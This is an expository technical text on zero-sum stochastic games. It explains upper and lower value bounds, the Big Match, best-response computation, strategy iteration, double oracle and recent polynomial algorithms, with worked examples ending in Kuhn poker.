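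If each teammate tosses a separate coin, the team wins with probability ¼ whatever B does, and no other pair of separate probabilities guarantees more. If B tosses a coin, the team's best reply is to agree on a side in advance, which wins half the time, and B can't hold the team to less. The lower value is therefore ¼ and the upper value is ½. If the teammates could both see a coin toss hidden from B, they could guarantee ½ and the gap would close. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2021), in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games*, note that games between teams may have no equilibrium when teammates randomise independently.

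*Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Kartik and Nayyar, 2019) studies finite-horizon games between two players who may each have private information. It replaces each player with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players know. In every period, the coordinator picks a rule that turns the player's private information into action probabilities. Both coordinators also see all the rules picked so far, so they can calculate the probability of each combination of the game's state and the players' private information. These probabilities serve as the state in two dynamic programs. In one, A's coordinator picks first in each period, and in the other, B's does.

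Call the results $W_1$ when A's coordinator picks first and $W_2$ when B's does. Kartik and Nayyar prove that they lie between the lower and upper values of the original game:

$$L\;\le\;\underline{V}\;\le\;W_1\;\le\;W_2\;\le\;\overline{V}\;\le\;U.$$

Seeing earlier rules helps only the side that announces its policy first, because that side can make its policy react to the opponent's rules. The side that replies already knows the announced policy and can predict every rule it will produce, so it learns nothing new from seeing them. The lower value can therefore only rise, and the upper value can only fall.

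Unlike $L$ and $U$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ don't enclose the lower and upper values. But if they differ, the game has no value, and no pair of policies can have a gap smaller than $W_2-W_1$. The team game has only one period, so there are no earlier rules to see, and the two programs give exactly ¼ and ½. If a game has a value, both programs give that value. Kartik and Nayyar point out that the game always has a value when both players remember everything they have seen and done. Kartik and colleagues extend the bounds to teams and show that $W_2$ equals the upper value when the maximising team has no private information and the minimising team knows everything the maximising team knows.

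### The Big Match

Even if a game has a value, the two bounds can fail to meet because the policies come from too narrow a class. This happens in the Big Match, which *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) describes as a prediction game. A earns 1 each time A correctly predicts B's choice. Predicting left is the "stop" action from the first section, and it freezes that period's payoff for the rest of the game.

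If B tosses a coin every period, A's expected payoff is ½ in each period whatever A does, so $U=½$. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved in 1968 that the game's value under the long-run average payoff is also ½. B's policy is therefore optimal, and any gap between the bounds is due to A's policy.

No stationary policy guarantees A more than 0 in the long run (see the first section), so the gap is at least ½ for such policies. For example, if A predicts left with probability 0.01 in every period, B always picks right. A then earns 1 per period for 99 periods on average and 0 forever after.

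With discounting, a stationary policy is enough for A to guarantee ½ per period, where the payoff per period is the discounted total multiplied by $1-\gamma$. A predicts left with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is about 0.0099 for $\gamma=0.99$. But if A uses 0.0099 and the discount factor is really 0.9999, A guarantees only about 0.01, because B can always pick right and wait for A to wrongly predict left.

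A clock doesn't help A in the long run. Suppose A's probability of predicting left depends only on the period. B can calculate a period $N$ after which A is very unlikely to predict left for the first time. B picks right up to $N$ and left afterwards. If A has predicted left by period $N$, the payoff is 0 forever. Otherwise, A will probably predict right in every later period and be wrong each time.

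A has to react to what B has done. The counting policy from the first section does this by predicting left with probability $1/(m+M+1)^2$. To prove that this policy guarantees A at least $M/(2(M+1))$ in the long run, Renault values an unfinished game at ½ and a frozen one at its permanent payoff, and shows that B can't push the expected value below that guarantee.

When $M=9$, the guarantee is 0.45. A first predicts left with probability 0.01. If B picks left, A wins permanently with probability 0.01. Otherwise the count falls by one and A continues as if $M$ were 8, with a guarantee of 0.444. The average is $0.01+0.99\times0.444=0.45$. If B picks right, A loses permanently with probability 0.01 and otherwise continues as if $M$ were 10, with a guarantee of 0.4545. The average is $0.99\times0.4545=0.45$, the same as when B picks left.

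Valuing an unfinished game at ½ is justified because A is certain to predict left once the count reaches $-M$. While play continues, B must therefore have picked right nearly half the time or more, and A earned 1 each time B did so. Over $n$ periods, any shortfall from half lowers A's guarantee by at most $M/(2n)$. In the long run, the gap between the bounds given by this policy and B's coin is $1/(2(M+1))$, which we can make as small as we like by increasing $M$.

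Keeping the count takes more memory as play continues, because the count can take more and more values. Hansen and colleagues prove that no policy with a fixed, finite number of memory settings can guarantee A more than 0 in long games if B can see the current setting, even if A also has a clock. They also prove that every finite stochastic game has near-optimal policies whose number of visible settings grows only with the logarithm of the number of periods, provided that the memory updates are partly random. Earlier work showed that finitely many settings and a clock are enough in the Big Match if A can hide the memory. But B then has to guess A's current setting, so computing $L$ requires solving a POMDP.

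Many games don't have this problem because both players have optimal stationary policies for the long-run average. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, lists alternating games and games in which one player controls all the transitions as examples.

Neyman also shows that the Big Match can have no value if we measure long-run payoffs differently. He considers weighting rules that don't change when every period is shifted by one. Some of these rules count only longer and longer blocks of periods, spaced so far apart that they make up a vanishing share of the game. Under one such rule, which both players know in advance, A can't guarantee any positive payoff, while B still can't hold A below ½. Under other rules, the most A can guarantee can be anywhere between 0 and ½.

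Bounds from stationary policies don't depend on which of these rules is used. When one player's policy is fixed and stationary, the opponent faces an ordinary MDP, and Neyman proves that the best response then earns the same payoff under every such rule.

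## Games with visible states: exact best responses and closing the gap

If both players see the state and the list of states fits in a computer's memory, standard methods can solve the MDP that remains when one player's policy is fixed. This gives exact values for $L$ and $U$, and an algorithm can use the best responses to improve both policies until the gap between $L$ and $U$ closes.

### Computing the best response

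With a finite horizon, one pass backwards from the last period is enough, as in the two-period game. An infinite horizon needs other methods, which can be compared on a game with a single state. A picks top or bottom and B picks left or right. B pays A 3 for top and left, 6 for top and right, 2 for bottom and left, and 1 for bottom and right. The discount factor is 0.75. The game ends with probability 2/3 after top and right, and always continues after any other pair of choices.

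The value of this game is 8. If A always plays top, B's best reply is to always play right. A then gets 6 immediately plus a quarter of the total $V$ ($0.75\times1/3=0.25$), so $V=6+0.25V$, which gives $V=8$. If B always plays right, A can't get more than 8.

Now suppose B tosses a fair coin to choose the column. The top row pays A 4.5 on average and the future counts for half, because $0.75\times(0.5\times1+0.5\times1/3)=0.5$. The bottom row pays 1.5 and the future counts for 0.75. The Bellman equation is

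$$U=\max(4.5+0.5\,U,\;\;1.5+0.75\,U).$$

Value iteration is Shapley's iteration with one player's policy fixed. Starting from 0, it gives 4.5, 6.75, 7.875 and 8.44, rising towards 9. The first three guesses are below 8, so reporting any of them as an upper bound would be wrong. One remedy is to add a margin. If the last round changed no guess by more than $d$, the true payoff is at most $d\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ above the latest guess. After the third round, this gives a loose but valid bound of $7.875+3\times1.125=11.25$. The other remedy is to start from an upper bound. A never gets more than 6 in a period, so the total can't exceed 24. Starting from 24, the guesses fall to 19.5, 16.1, 13.6 and so on. Each is a valid upper bound, so we can stop after any round.

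Policy iteration starts from a policy for A instead of a guess. It computes the policy's exact payoff by solving linear equations, one per state, and then switches to a better action wherever there is one. Always playing the bottom row earns 6 against B's coin. If the future is worth 6, playing top now earns $4.5+3=7.5$, so A switches. Always playing top earns 9, and with a future worth 9, playing bottom now earns only 8.25, so the method stops with $U=9$. Policy iteration always stops because there are finitely many pure stationary policies and each switch improves the payoff.

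The same MDP is also a linear program, which means minimising or maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. For A's best response to B's policy $\sigma$, the program is

$$\text{minimise }\sum_s v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\ge r^\sigma(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p^\sigma(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a.$$

In the one-state game the two constraints reduce to $v\ge9$ and $v\ge6$, so the smallest $v$ that satisfies both is 9. Any $v$ that satisfies the constraints is an upper bound on the value of the game, so 10 is also a valid bound.

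Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that the older polynomial methods for linear programming are only weakly polynomial, meaning they may need more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. In November 2026 OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm, for which the number of operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. For a best response, these are the numbers of states and actions. A discount factor very close to 1 therefore no longer adds operations, although it badly slows value iteration.

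### Best cycles

Many alternating games have no chance moves. Such a game is a directed graph in which the points are positions and the arrows are moves, each with a payoff. If B's policy is fixed and stationary, each of B's positions has only one arrow out, so only A has choices left to make. If A's policy is also stationary, play eventually returns to an earlier position and then repeats the same cycle forever. The long-run average payoff is the average on that cycle, so A's best response is to go to the reachable cycle with the best average payoff for A.

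There may be far too many cycles to list, but Richard Karp showed in 1978 how to avoid listing them. Let $D_k(v)$ be the largest total payoff of any walk of exactly $k$ moves from a starting position to $v$. In a graph with $n$ positions, the best reachable average is

$$\max_v\ \min_{0\le k<n}\ \frac{D_n(v)-D_k(v)}{n-k},$$

where we skip any $v$ or $k$ for which no such walk exists. Suppose the move from position 1 to position 2 pays 4, the move from 2 to 3 pays 5, and the moves from 2 and 3 back to 1 pay nothing. Starting from 1, the best three-move walk back to 1 earns 9 and the only three-move walk to 2 earns 8. The formula gives 3 for position 1 and 2 for position 2. The best average is therefore 3, which comes from going round all three positions.

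With discounting, the payoff also depends on the moves A makes before reaching the cycle. Lu and colleagues compute the best walk of each length between each pair of positions. They then pick the best combination of a walk of $a$ moves from the start to some position $v$ and a closed walk of $b$ moves from $v$, which A repeats forever. If the walks' discounted totals are $D_a$ and $D_b$, the payoff is $D_a+\gamma^aD_b/(1-\gamma^b)$. Neither walk needs more than $n$ moves, so the number of combinations is manageable for any discount factor.

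### A policy as a certificate

Claims about the value of an alternating game are easy to check when best responses are easy to compute. To prove that the value is at least 10, one can write down an optimal policy for A, which specifies one action per state. Anyone can then check the claim by solving B's MDP and confirming that $L\ge10$. If the value is below 10, an optimal policy for B proves it in the same way, because solving A's MDP gives $U<10$.

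A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" does. Simple stochastic games are alternating games with chance moves in which A wins by reaching a target. Anne Condon showed in 1992 that the question of whether A can win with at least a given probability is in both NP and coNP. The argument also covers alternating games with discounted or average payoffs, because they too have optimal pure stationary policies, and fixing one player's policy leaves an MDP that can be solved in polynomial time.

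Membership in both NP and coNP suggests that a problem is not among the hardest in NP. If it were, the two classes would be equal, which few researchers believe. Linear programming and primality testing were both known to be in NP and coNP before anyone had a polynomial algorithm for them.

Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, describe the corresponding test for a pair of policies, which computes a best response to each policy and checks whether either player gains by switching. If neither player gains from any position, both policies are optimal and the payoffs are the values. This is the same as checking that the gap is zero everywhere.

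In simultaneous games, an optimal policy may need irrational probabilities, which can't be written out in full, so Asadi and Chatterjee use a nearly optimal policy as the certificate. Their checker approximates the best-response payoff in the resulting MDP by computing an interval that contains it and shrinking the interval until it is narrow enough. They use the same check in alternating games with more than two players. With everyone else's policy fixed, it compares an upper bound on what a player could earn by switching policies with a lower bound on what that player earns now.

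### How hard the full game is

Checking a policy is much easier than finding the best one. In an alternating game where A moves at 100 positions and has two choices at each, A has $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) pure stationary policies. A computer can quickly find the guarantee of any one of them, but it can't try them all.

For decades, it was not known whether several kinds of game had polynomial algorithms. Lu and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen showing that a polynomial algorithm for simple stochastic games would also solve stochastic mean-payoff games, which are alternating games with chance moves and long-run average payoffs. It would also solve discounted games, even when the discount factor is part of the input and may be extremely close to 1.

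The answer came in steps during 2026. Before that, according to Dorfman and Zwick, the fastest algorithms for mean-payoff games without chance moves either took polynomial time only when the payoffs were small whole numbers, or used random choices and took subexponential time. Subexponential means that the exponent grows more slowly than the size of the game. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) reports that Feodorov and Haslebacher then found a subexponential algorithm that needs no random choices and also handles simple stochastic games.

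OpenAI followed with quasipolynomial algorithms, first for games without chance moves in September and then for stochastic mean-payoff games in October. The October algorithm takes about $2^{c(\log_2\ell)^2}$ steps on an input of $\ell$ bits, for some constant $c$. With $c=1$ and 1,000 bits, that is about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with $10^{301}$ for $2^\ell$. The algorithm only decides which positions have a value of at least zero, but subtracting $t$ from every payoff lets it test whether a value is at least $t$, so we can find the value by binary search.

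By late November there was a polynomial algorithm for finding an optimal strategy in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information, which include all the alternating games here. Kalai (2026) lists it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. That same month, Asadi and Chatterjee still called finding such an algorithm a major open problem.

A lemma in Lu and colleagues' paper leads to the same result. The values of a discounted game are the fixed point of its Shapley equation, the one list of guesses that the right-hand side leaves unchanged. If $\gamma$ differs from 1 only in its thirtieth decimal place, Shapley's iteration needs around $10^{30}$ rounds to get close to this list. Lu and colleagues show how to find a nearly fixed point in time polynomial in the number of positions and the number of digits of accuracy. Their method, adapted from OpenAI's work on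 linear programming, works for any rule that never moves two lists of guesses further apart, with distance measured as the largest difference in any one position. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026) explains that a sufficiently accurate answer to this fixed-point problem gives an exact solution of a simple stochastic game, and the older equivalences extend this result to the rest.

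Lu and colleagues' main theorem is that stochastic mean-payoff games with a fixed number $k$ of chance positions can be solved in strongly polynomial time. Their algorithm takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, where $N$ measures the size of the graph. This count doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs or the number of digits in the probabilities. But each extra chance position roughly doubles the exponent, so in practice $k$ has to be very small.

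### Knowing one optimal policy

Suppose we already have an optimal policy for B. A's best response to it earns exactly $V$, so we know the value from every position. We don't necessarily have an optimal policy for A, though, because a best response to an optimal policy can be a bad policy.

We have already seen a poor best response in the two-period game, where the players choose simultaneously. Dorfman and Zwick show that even a best response to an optimal policy can be poor in alternating games without chance. They use an example with two positions, X and Y. B moves at X and A moves at Y, and each player can stay put or cross to the other position. Staying has a payoff of 0, and crossing in either direction has a payoff of −1, though any negative payoff would work.

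Under long-run average payoffs, both positions have value 0, which B can secure by always staying at X. If A starts at Y and crosses, A loses 1 once and then gets 0 forever, which averages 0. Crossing and staying are therefore both best responses to B's optimal policy. But if A is committed to crossing, B can cross too, and they go back and forth forever, so A averages −1. The upper bound of 0 is exact, but crossing guarantees A only −1.

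With discounting, the values would be enough to avoid the mistake, because A could choose an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation at each position. As Dorfman and Zwick note, this takes only linear time. With average payoffs, a single loss of 1 disappears from the average, so A can't tell from the values alone which of two moves is better. A also needs the biases, which measure how much better one position is than another in total payoff when the averages are equal. In the example, X has a bias of −1 and Y has a bias of 0. The payoff plus the next bias is 0 if A stays at Y and $-1-1=-2$ if A crosses, so A should stay.

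Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding A's optimal policy from B's is as hard as solving the game from scratch. A fast method for doing so could be used to solve any mean-payoff game without chance moves. The key step starts from a game in which all values are 0 but the optimal policies are unknown. They give B an extra move at each of B's positions, leading to an exit where the payoff is 0 forever. Leaving at once is now optimal for B, and all values are still 0. This policy contains no information about the original game, but the method can use it to find an optimal policy for A. Since B could also ignore the exits and play any of the old policies, A's policy must be optimal in the original game as well.

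The remaining step is to turn an arbitrary game into one where all values are 0. Dorfman and Zwick first add moves that raise the value of every position to the highest value in the game. They then combine this game with its negative, so that the two unknown values cancel. They use the optimal policies of the combined game to find the highest value and at least some of the positions that have it. They remove those positions and repeat the procedure on the smaller game, at most as many times as there are positions.

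Mean-payoff games had no known polynomial algorithm when Dorfman and Zwick wrote their paper, and their result explained why a seemingly one-player problem had none either. The polynomial algorithm that now exists for the full game also finds A's optimal policy, but a single best-response calculation still doesn't.

### Strategy iteration

A best response can be used to improve the policy it was computed against. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp published the basic method, strategy iteration, in 1966 for games with average payoffs. The discounted version starts with any stationary policy for A and solves B's MDP, which gives A's guarantee $L(s)$ from every state. It then uses these guarantees as continuation values in the Shapley equation, and A's new policy in each state is the optimal mixed strategy in the resulting matrix game. The method repeats these steps with the new policy.

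A's guarantee never falls from one round to the next. By B's Bellman equation, A's old mix secures $L(s)$ in each state $s$ if the next state $s'$ is worth $L(s')$. The new mix is optimal for the same matrix, so it secures at least as much, and playing it in every period guarantees at least $L(s)$. It also guarantees at least the value of the matrix, so A's largest exploitability is multiplied by at most $\gamma$ in every round, and the method never needs more rounds than Shapley's iteration from the same starting point.

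The method also works in the two-period game. Let A start by playing the top row everywhere. B's best response holds A to 8 in state 2, −10 in state 3 and 0.9 overall. With 8 and −10 as continuation values, the first-period matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix}4.6&0.9\\3.2&7\end{bmatrix},$$

and A's optimal mix plays the top row with probability 0.507. In state 2 A switches to the bottom row, which guarantees 10. B's best response to this new policy gives $L=4.96$. In the next round the continuation values are exactly right, A plays each row half the time, and $L=5$.

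If we swap the players' roles, the same method lowers $U$, and running both versions closes the gap from both sides. In an alternating game the best mix is a single action, so the method has finitely many policies to go through and ends with an exact solution. In a simultaneous game, it may only approach the value.

*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) notes that policy iteration works very well in practice, although its worst case is exponential. It proves that variants of the method take polynomial time on average when the payoffs are changed slightly at random, so bad cases are rare and small changes usually remove them. Thomas Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick proved in 2013 that strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for alternating games with a fixed discount factor. But their bound grows with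 $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is a problem if the aim is the long-run average, because Lu and colleagues point out that the discount factor may then have to be exponentially close to 1.

### A shortcut that can fail

Strategy iteration solves an MDP in every round. In 1969, Moshe Pollatschek and Benjamin Avi-Itzhak proposed a version that needs less computation per round. It solves the matrix games to get a policy for each player, then uses the payoff when both players follow these policies as the next guess. Because both policies are fixed, computing this payoff only requires solving a system of linear equations.

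J. van der Wal showed in 1978 that the method may never converge, contradicting a published proof that it did. It fails in the one-state game from the start of this section, whose value is 8. With a first guess of 0, the best choices are top and left. If both players repeat them forever, A gets $3/(1-0.75)=12$. With a guess of 12, the matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix}12&9\\11&10\end{bmatrix},$$

and the best choices are bottom and right, which earn A a total of $1/(1-0.75)=4$. With a guess of 4, the best choices are top and left again, and the guesses alternate between 12 and 4 forever.

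The payoff of two fixed policies can be on either side of the value, so a new guess may overshoot. Hoffman and Karp's method can't do this because its guesses are guarantees, which always stay on the same side. The extra best responses would also have settled this example immediately:

| Policies | Payoff of the pair | $L$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| top and left | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| bottom and right | 4 | 4 | 8 |

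The highest $L$ and the lowest $U$ are both 8, so top from the first pair and right from the second are optimal.

### Double oracle

Strategy iteration goes through every state in each round. The double oracle method, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, instead keeps a short list of pure policies for each player. It solves the matrix game in which each player may only mix policies from their own list. Then it computes each player's best response to the other's mix, among all policies, and adds it to that player's list. The best responses also give $L$ and $U$ for the current mixes. If neither player can do better with a policy outside their list, the gap is zero and both mixes are optimal in the full game.

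Take the first-period matrix of the two-period game,

$$\begin{bmatrix}6&2\\4&8\end{bmatrix},$$

and start with only the top row for A and the left column for B:

| Round | A's list | B's list | Value with these lists | $L$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top | left | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | top | left, right | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | top, bottom | left, right | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In round 1, the top row is already a best reply to the left column, but B can hold A to 2 by switching to the right column. B adds that column and plays it in round 2. A's best reply is now the bottom row, which earns 8. With both rows and both columns available, the players can use their optimal mixes, and the gap closes.

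The gap grew from 4 to 6 in round 2 because B's new policy was worse than the old one. We should therefore keep the best bounds from all rounds, which are still 2 and 6 after round 2.

The method had to add every row and column when there were only two of each. It does better on the two-period game, where a pure policy also has to specify what to do in the second period. In every state, A starts with the top row and B with the left column. The table lists actions for states 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

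| Round | $L$ | $U$ | Policy A adds | Policy B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 11.8 | bottom, bottom, bottom | right, left, right |
| 2 | 3.4 | 8 | bottom, bottom, top | left, left, right |
| 3 | 4.31 | 5.69 | top, bottom, top | none |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | none | none |

Each player has eight pure policies that depend only on the state, and the method finishes with four of A's and three of B's. The method always ends because every round except the last adds at least one new policy, but in the worst case it lists every policy.

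A mix of whole policies also makes the best response slightly harder to compute. In round 3, A plays "top, top, top" with probability 0.52 and "bottom, bottom, top" with probability 0.48. B doesn't see which one A has drawn, but can infer it from A's first move and then knows which row A will play in state 2. By Kuhn's theorem, we can replace the mix with a policy that randomises at each move and conditions later moves on the first. B's MDP then has to include A's first move in its state.

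### Halving the gap every round

If $\gamma=0.99$, strategy iteration is guaranteed in general to reduce the largest exploitability by at least 1% each round, so halving it could take 69 rounds. Lu and colleagues' method halves the largest gap every round, whatever the discount factor. Its basic form applies to discounted alternating games without chance moves.

Each round starts with a pure stationary policy for each player and computes the exact guarantees $L(i)$ and $U(i)$ from every position $i$. Let $W$ be the largest gap at any position. If $W=0$, both policies are optimal. Otherwise, let $y(i)$ be the midpoint of $L(i)$ and $U(i)$, and let $H=W/4$. For a move from $i$ to $j$ with payoff $r$, the method computes

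$$c=r+\gamma\,y(j)-y(i),$$

which is how much the move would earn above the midpoint at $i$ if the midpoint at $j$ were right.

The next step finds a correction $u(i)$ to every midpoint. At each of A's positions, the correction should equal the largest value of $c+u(j)$ over the available moves, and at each of B's positions it should equal the smallest. If this value is above $H$ or below $-H$, the method clips it to $H$ or $-H$. The clipping ensures that a solution exists and that no correction is larger than a quarter of the gap. The corrected midpoint, minus and plus $H$, gives two target values:

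$$z^-(i)=y(i)+u(i)-H,\qquad z^+(i)=y(i)+u(i)+H.$$

Where $z^-(i)$ is above A's current guarantee, A switches to the move that attained the maximum. Where $z^+(i)$ is below B's current guarantee, B switches to the move that attained the minimum. All other moves stay the same. Lu and colleagues prove that A's new guarantee is at least $z^-(i)$ and B's is at most $z^+(i)$ at every position. These two bounds are $2H=W/2$ apart, so every new gap is at most half the old maximum.

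To see why A can reach the target, take a position where $z^-(i)$ is above $L(i)$. The midpoint is at most $W/2=2H$ above $L(i)$, so a correction of $-H$ would have put $z^-(i)$ at or below $L(i)$. The lower clip therefore can't have been active there, which means that $c+u(j)\ge u(i)$ for the move A switches to, or for every move B has if the position is B's. If we put in the definitions, the payoff now plus the discounted target at the next position exceeds the target at $i$ by

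$$r+\gamma z^-(j)-z^-(i)=\big(c+u(j)-u(i)\big)+(1-\gamma)\big(H-u(j)\big).$$

Neither bracket on the right can be negative, because no correction exceeds $H$. The payoff from each move plus the target at the next position is therefore at least the target at the current position. Where the old guarantee is the higher of the two, A's old move satisfies the same inequality. Applying this inequality at every move shows that A earns at least the target.

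We can try this on Dorfman and Zwick's two positions with $\gamma=0.9$. Suppose A crosses at Y, the bad best response, and B stays at X. If B replies to A's policy by crossing too, A loses 1 in every period, so $L=-1/(1-0.9)=-10$ from both positions. Against B's policy, A can get 0 from both positions, so $U=0$. So $W=10$, the midpoints are −5 and $H=2.5$. Staying has $c=0-4.5+5=0.5$ and crossing has $c=-1-4.5+5=-0.5$.

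Staying at Y would raise the correction by 0.5 each time, so it reaches the clip, 2.5. At X, B compares staying with crossing, and crossing gives the smaller correction, $-0.5+2.5=2$. The targets for A are −5 at Y and −5.5 at X, and those for B are 0 and −0.5. A's target at Y is above −10, so A switches to staying. B's target at X is below 0, so B switches to crossing. Both new policies are optimal because the guarantees are now equal, at 0 from Y and −1 from X. The gap fell from 10 to 0 in one round, although the method only ensures a reduction to 5.

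Repeated halving alone would never prove that the gap reaches exactly zero, so Lu and colleagues also use the walks and cycles that determine each guarantee. Every guarantee is a sum of at most $n$ terms from one fixed list, and each term is a discounted payoff from the walk to the cycle or from the cycle itself. The possible nonzero gaps therefore fall into a limited number of size ranges, and that number depends on the size of the graph but not on the payoffs or the discount factor. Halving moves the largest gap through each range in polynomially many rounds, and after the last range the gap must be zero.

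Most of the work in each round is finding the corrections. The method first replaces the payoffs with short whole numbers that leave every relevant comparison unchanged. Then it uses the polynomial method for nearly fixed points and recovers the exact answer by linear programming.

To handle a chance position, Lu and colleagues replace it with an end point that pays an unknown amount $x$. The average over the position's possible next moves is above $x$ if $x$ is too low, below $x$ if $x$ is too high, and equal to $x$ only at the true value. The algorithm runs with $x$ left as a symbol. Whenever it has to compare two expressions that contain $x$, it solves a game with a trial number in place of $x$ to find out which is larger. Adding a chance position can therefore require a full solution of the simpler game for each comparison, which is why the exponent doubles.

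For long-run average payoffs, the algorithm first computes a discount factor so close to 1 that any policies optimal at that factor are also optimal at every higher factor below 1 and for the average payoff. It then solves the game with that discount factor and evaluates the resulting pair of policies without discounting by solving one more system of linear equations.

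## Games with hidden information: the best response in poker

In poker, each player holds cards that the other can't see. If we fix B's policy, A still faces a one-player problem, but A can't see the full state, so the problem is a POMDP instead of an MDP. A computer can still solve it exactly by working through every way the game can go, if there aren't too many. Researchers first did this for a popular form of poker in 2011. In 2015, researchers used the same calculation to bound the value of that game within an interval about 0.002 bets wide.

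### Game trees and information sets

A game tree shows every way a game can unfold. Play starts at the root, and each branch is either a player's action or a chance event, such as a deal of the cards. Every path ends at a leaf, which has a payoff. Each point in the tree, or node, represents everything that has happened so far, including which hidden cards were dealt.

An information set is a group of nodes that the player to act can't tell apart. If A holds a queen and B may hold a jack or a king, both possibilities are in the same information set for A. As *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) points out, A must use the same action probabilities at every node in the set. A policy therefore assigns action probabilities to each information set.

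A game tree can also represent simultaneous moves. In matching pennies, we can let A choose first and put B's two nodes, one for heads and one for tails, in the same information set, so that B moves second without knowing A's choice. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on machine learning for games with hidden information, treats simultaneous moves this way when computing best responses.

A player has perfect recall if they never forget their own actions or anything they saw before taking them. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) formally defines this to mean that, at all nodes in an information set, the player has passed through the same earlier information sets and taken the same actions there.

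Harold Kuhn's three-card poker, from 1950, is a small example. Players A and B each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. A moves first and can bet one more chip or pass. If A bets, B can call (match the bet) or fold. If A passes, B can pass too or bet, and A can then call or fold a bet. A player who folds loses one chip. Otherwise the player with the higher card wins two chips after a call, or one chip if both players passed.

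Each of the six possible deals has four nodes where a player must act and five ways for the game to end, so the tree has 24 decision nodes and 30 leaves. Each player sees only their own card, so the 24 nodes form 12 information sets of two nodes each.

### Computing the best response

Suppose B follows this policy:

| B's card | After A passes | After A bets |
|---|---|---|
| jack | bet half the time | fold |
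| queen | pass | call one time in three |
| king | bet | call |

To find A's best response, a program walks through the tree from the root to the leaves and back. On the way down, it gives every node $h$ a weight $w(h)$, called a reach probability, which is the product of the probabilities of all the chance events and B's actions on the path to $h$. The product leaves out A's own action probabilities. With perfect recall, A has taken the same actions on the way to every node in an information set, so including them would multiply all the weights in the set by the same number and wouldn't change which action is best.

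At the leaves, the program multiplies each payoff $u$ by its weight and adds up the results for the leaves that look the same to A:

$$W=\sum_z w(z)\,u(z).$$

It then passes these totals back up the tree. Where B or chance acts, it adds up the totals from the branches. Where A acts, it keeps the largest total, and the action that gives that total becomes part of the best response. The total at the root is $U$.

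Take the information set where A holds the queen, A has passed and B has bet. B has either the jack or the king, and each of these deals has probability 1/6. B bets half the time with the jack and always with the king, so the weights are $1/12$ for the jack and $1/6$ for the king. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, while folding always loses 1:

$$\text{call: }\tfrac1{12}\times2-\tfrac16\times2=-\tfrac16,\qquad \text{fold: }-\tfrac1{12}-\tfrac16=-\tfrac14.$$

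A should call. Dividing by the total weight, 1/4, gives expected payoffs at this point of −2/3 chips for calling and −1 for folding. The program can compare the actions without this division.

If the program picked an action at each node separately, A would call against the jack and fold against the king, for a total of 0. A can't do this in the real game without seeing B's card, so the program adds up each action's values across all the nodes in an information set before it picks an action.

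The program can now go back to A's first move with the queen. If A passes, the cases where B bets contribute −1/6 and the case where B passes with the jack and loses one chip contributes 1/12, for a total of −1/12. If A bets, B folds the jack and calls with the king, so the total is $1/6-2/6=-1/6$. A should therefore pass and then call if B bets.

With the king, passing is also better than betting, by 5/12 to 7/18, because B bluffs so often with the jack. With the jack, the best total is −1/3 whether A bets or passes. The upper bound is

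$$U=-\tfrac13-\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac5{12}=0.$$

For a lower bound, let A always pass first. If B bets, A folds the jack, calls with the king and calls half the time with the queen. B's best response is to bet only with the king. On average, B loses 1 with the jack, breaks even with the queen and wins 1.25 with the king. B therefore wins $(-1+0+1.25)/3=1/12$ per game, so $L=-1/12$.

The value lies between −1/12 and 0, and is in fact −1/18. B can hold A to that by bluffing with the jack one time in three instead of half the time, and A can guarantee it by calling with the queen one time in three. So the exploitability of B's policy in the table is 1/18, and that of A's is 1/36. Their average is 1/24, half the gap between the bounds.

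### The cost of one pass

The program visits each node once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. One pass is enough because B's policy is fixed. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) contrasts this with solving a game for both players, which takes repeated passes.

Trying A's pure policies one by one would take far longer. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information sets but more than $10^{86}$ pure policies. The tree walk never has to list them, because perfect recall lets it settle A's later choices before the earlier ones that lead to them. (Without perfect recall, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) explains, no efficient general method is likely to exist.)

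Linear programming can find the same best response. The method represents a policy by the probability of each sequence of the player's own actions. A's payoff against a fixed policy for B is linear in these probabilities, and the number of sequences is at most proportional to the size of the game tree. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to score game-playing programs.

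Even a single pass through a game's states can take too long. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear in stages: three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. Players bet before the flop and after each stage. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) count $9.17\times10^{17}$ game states. At three billion states per second, visiting them all would take about ten years.

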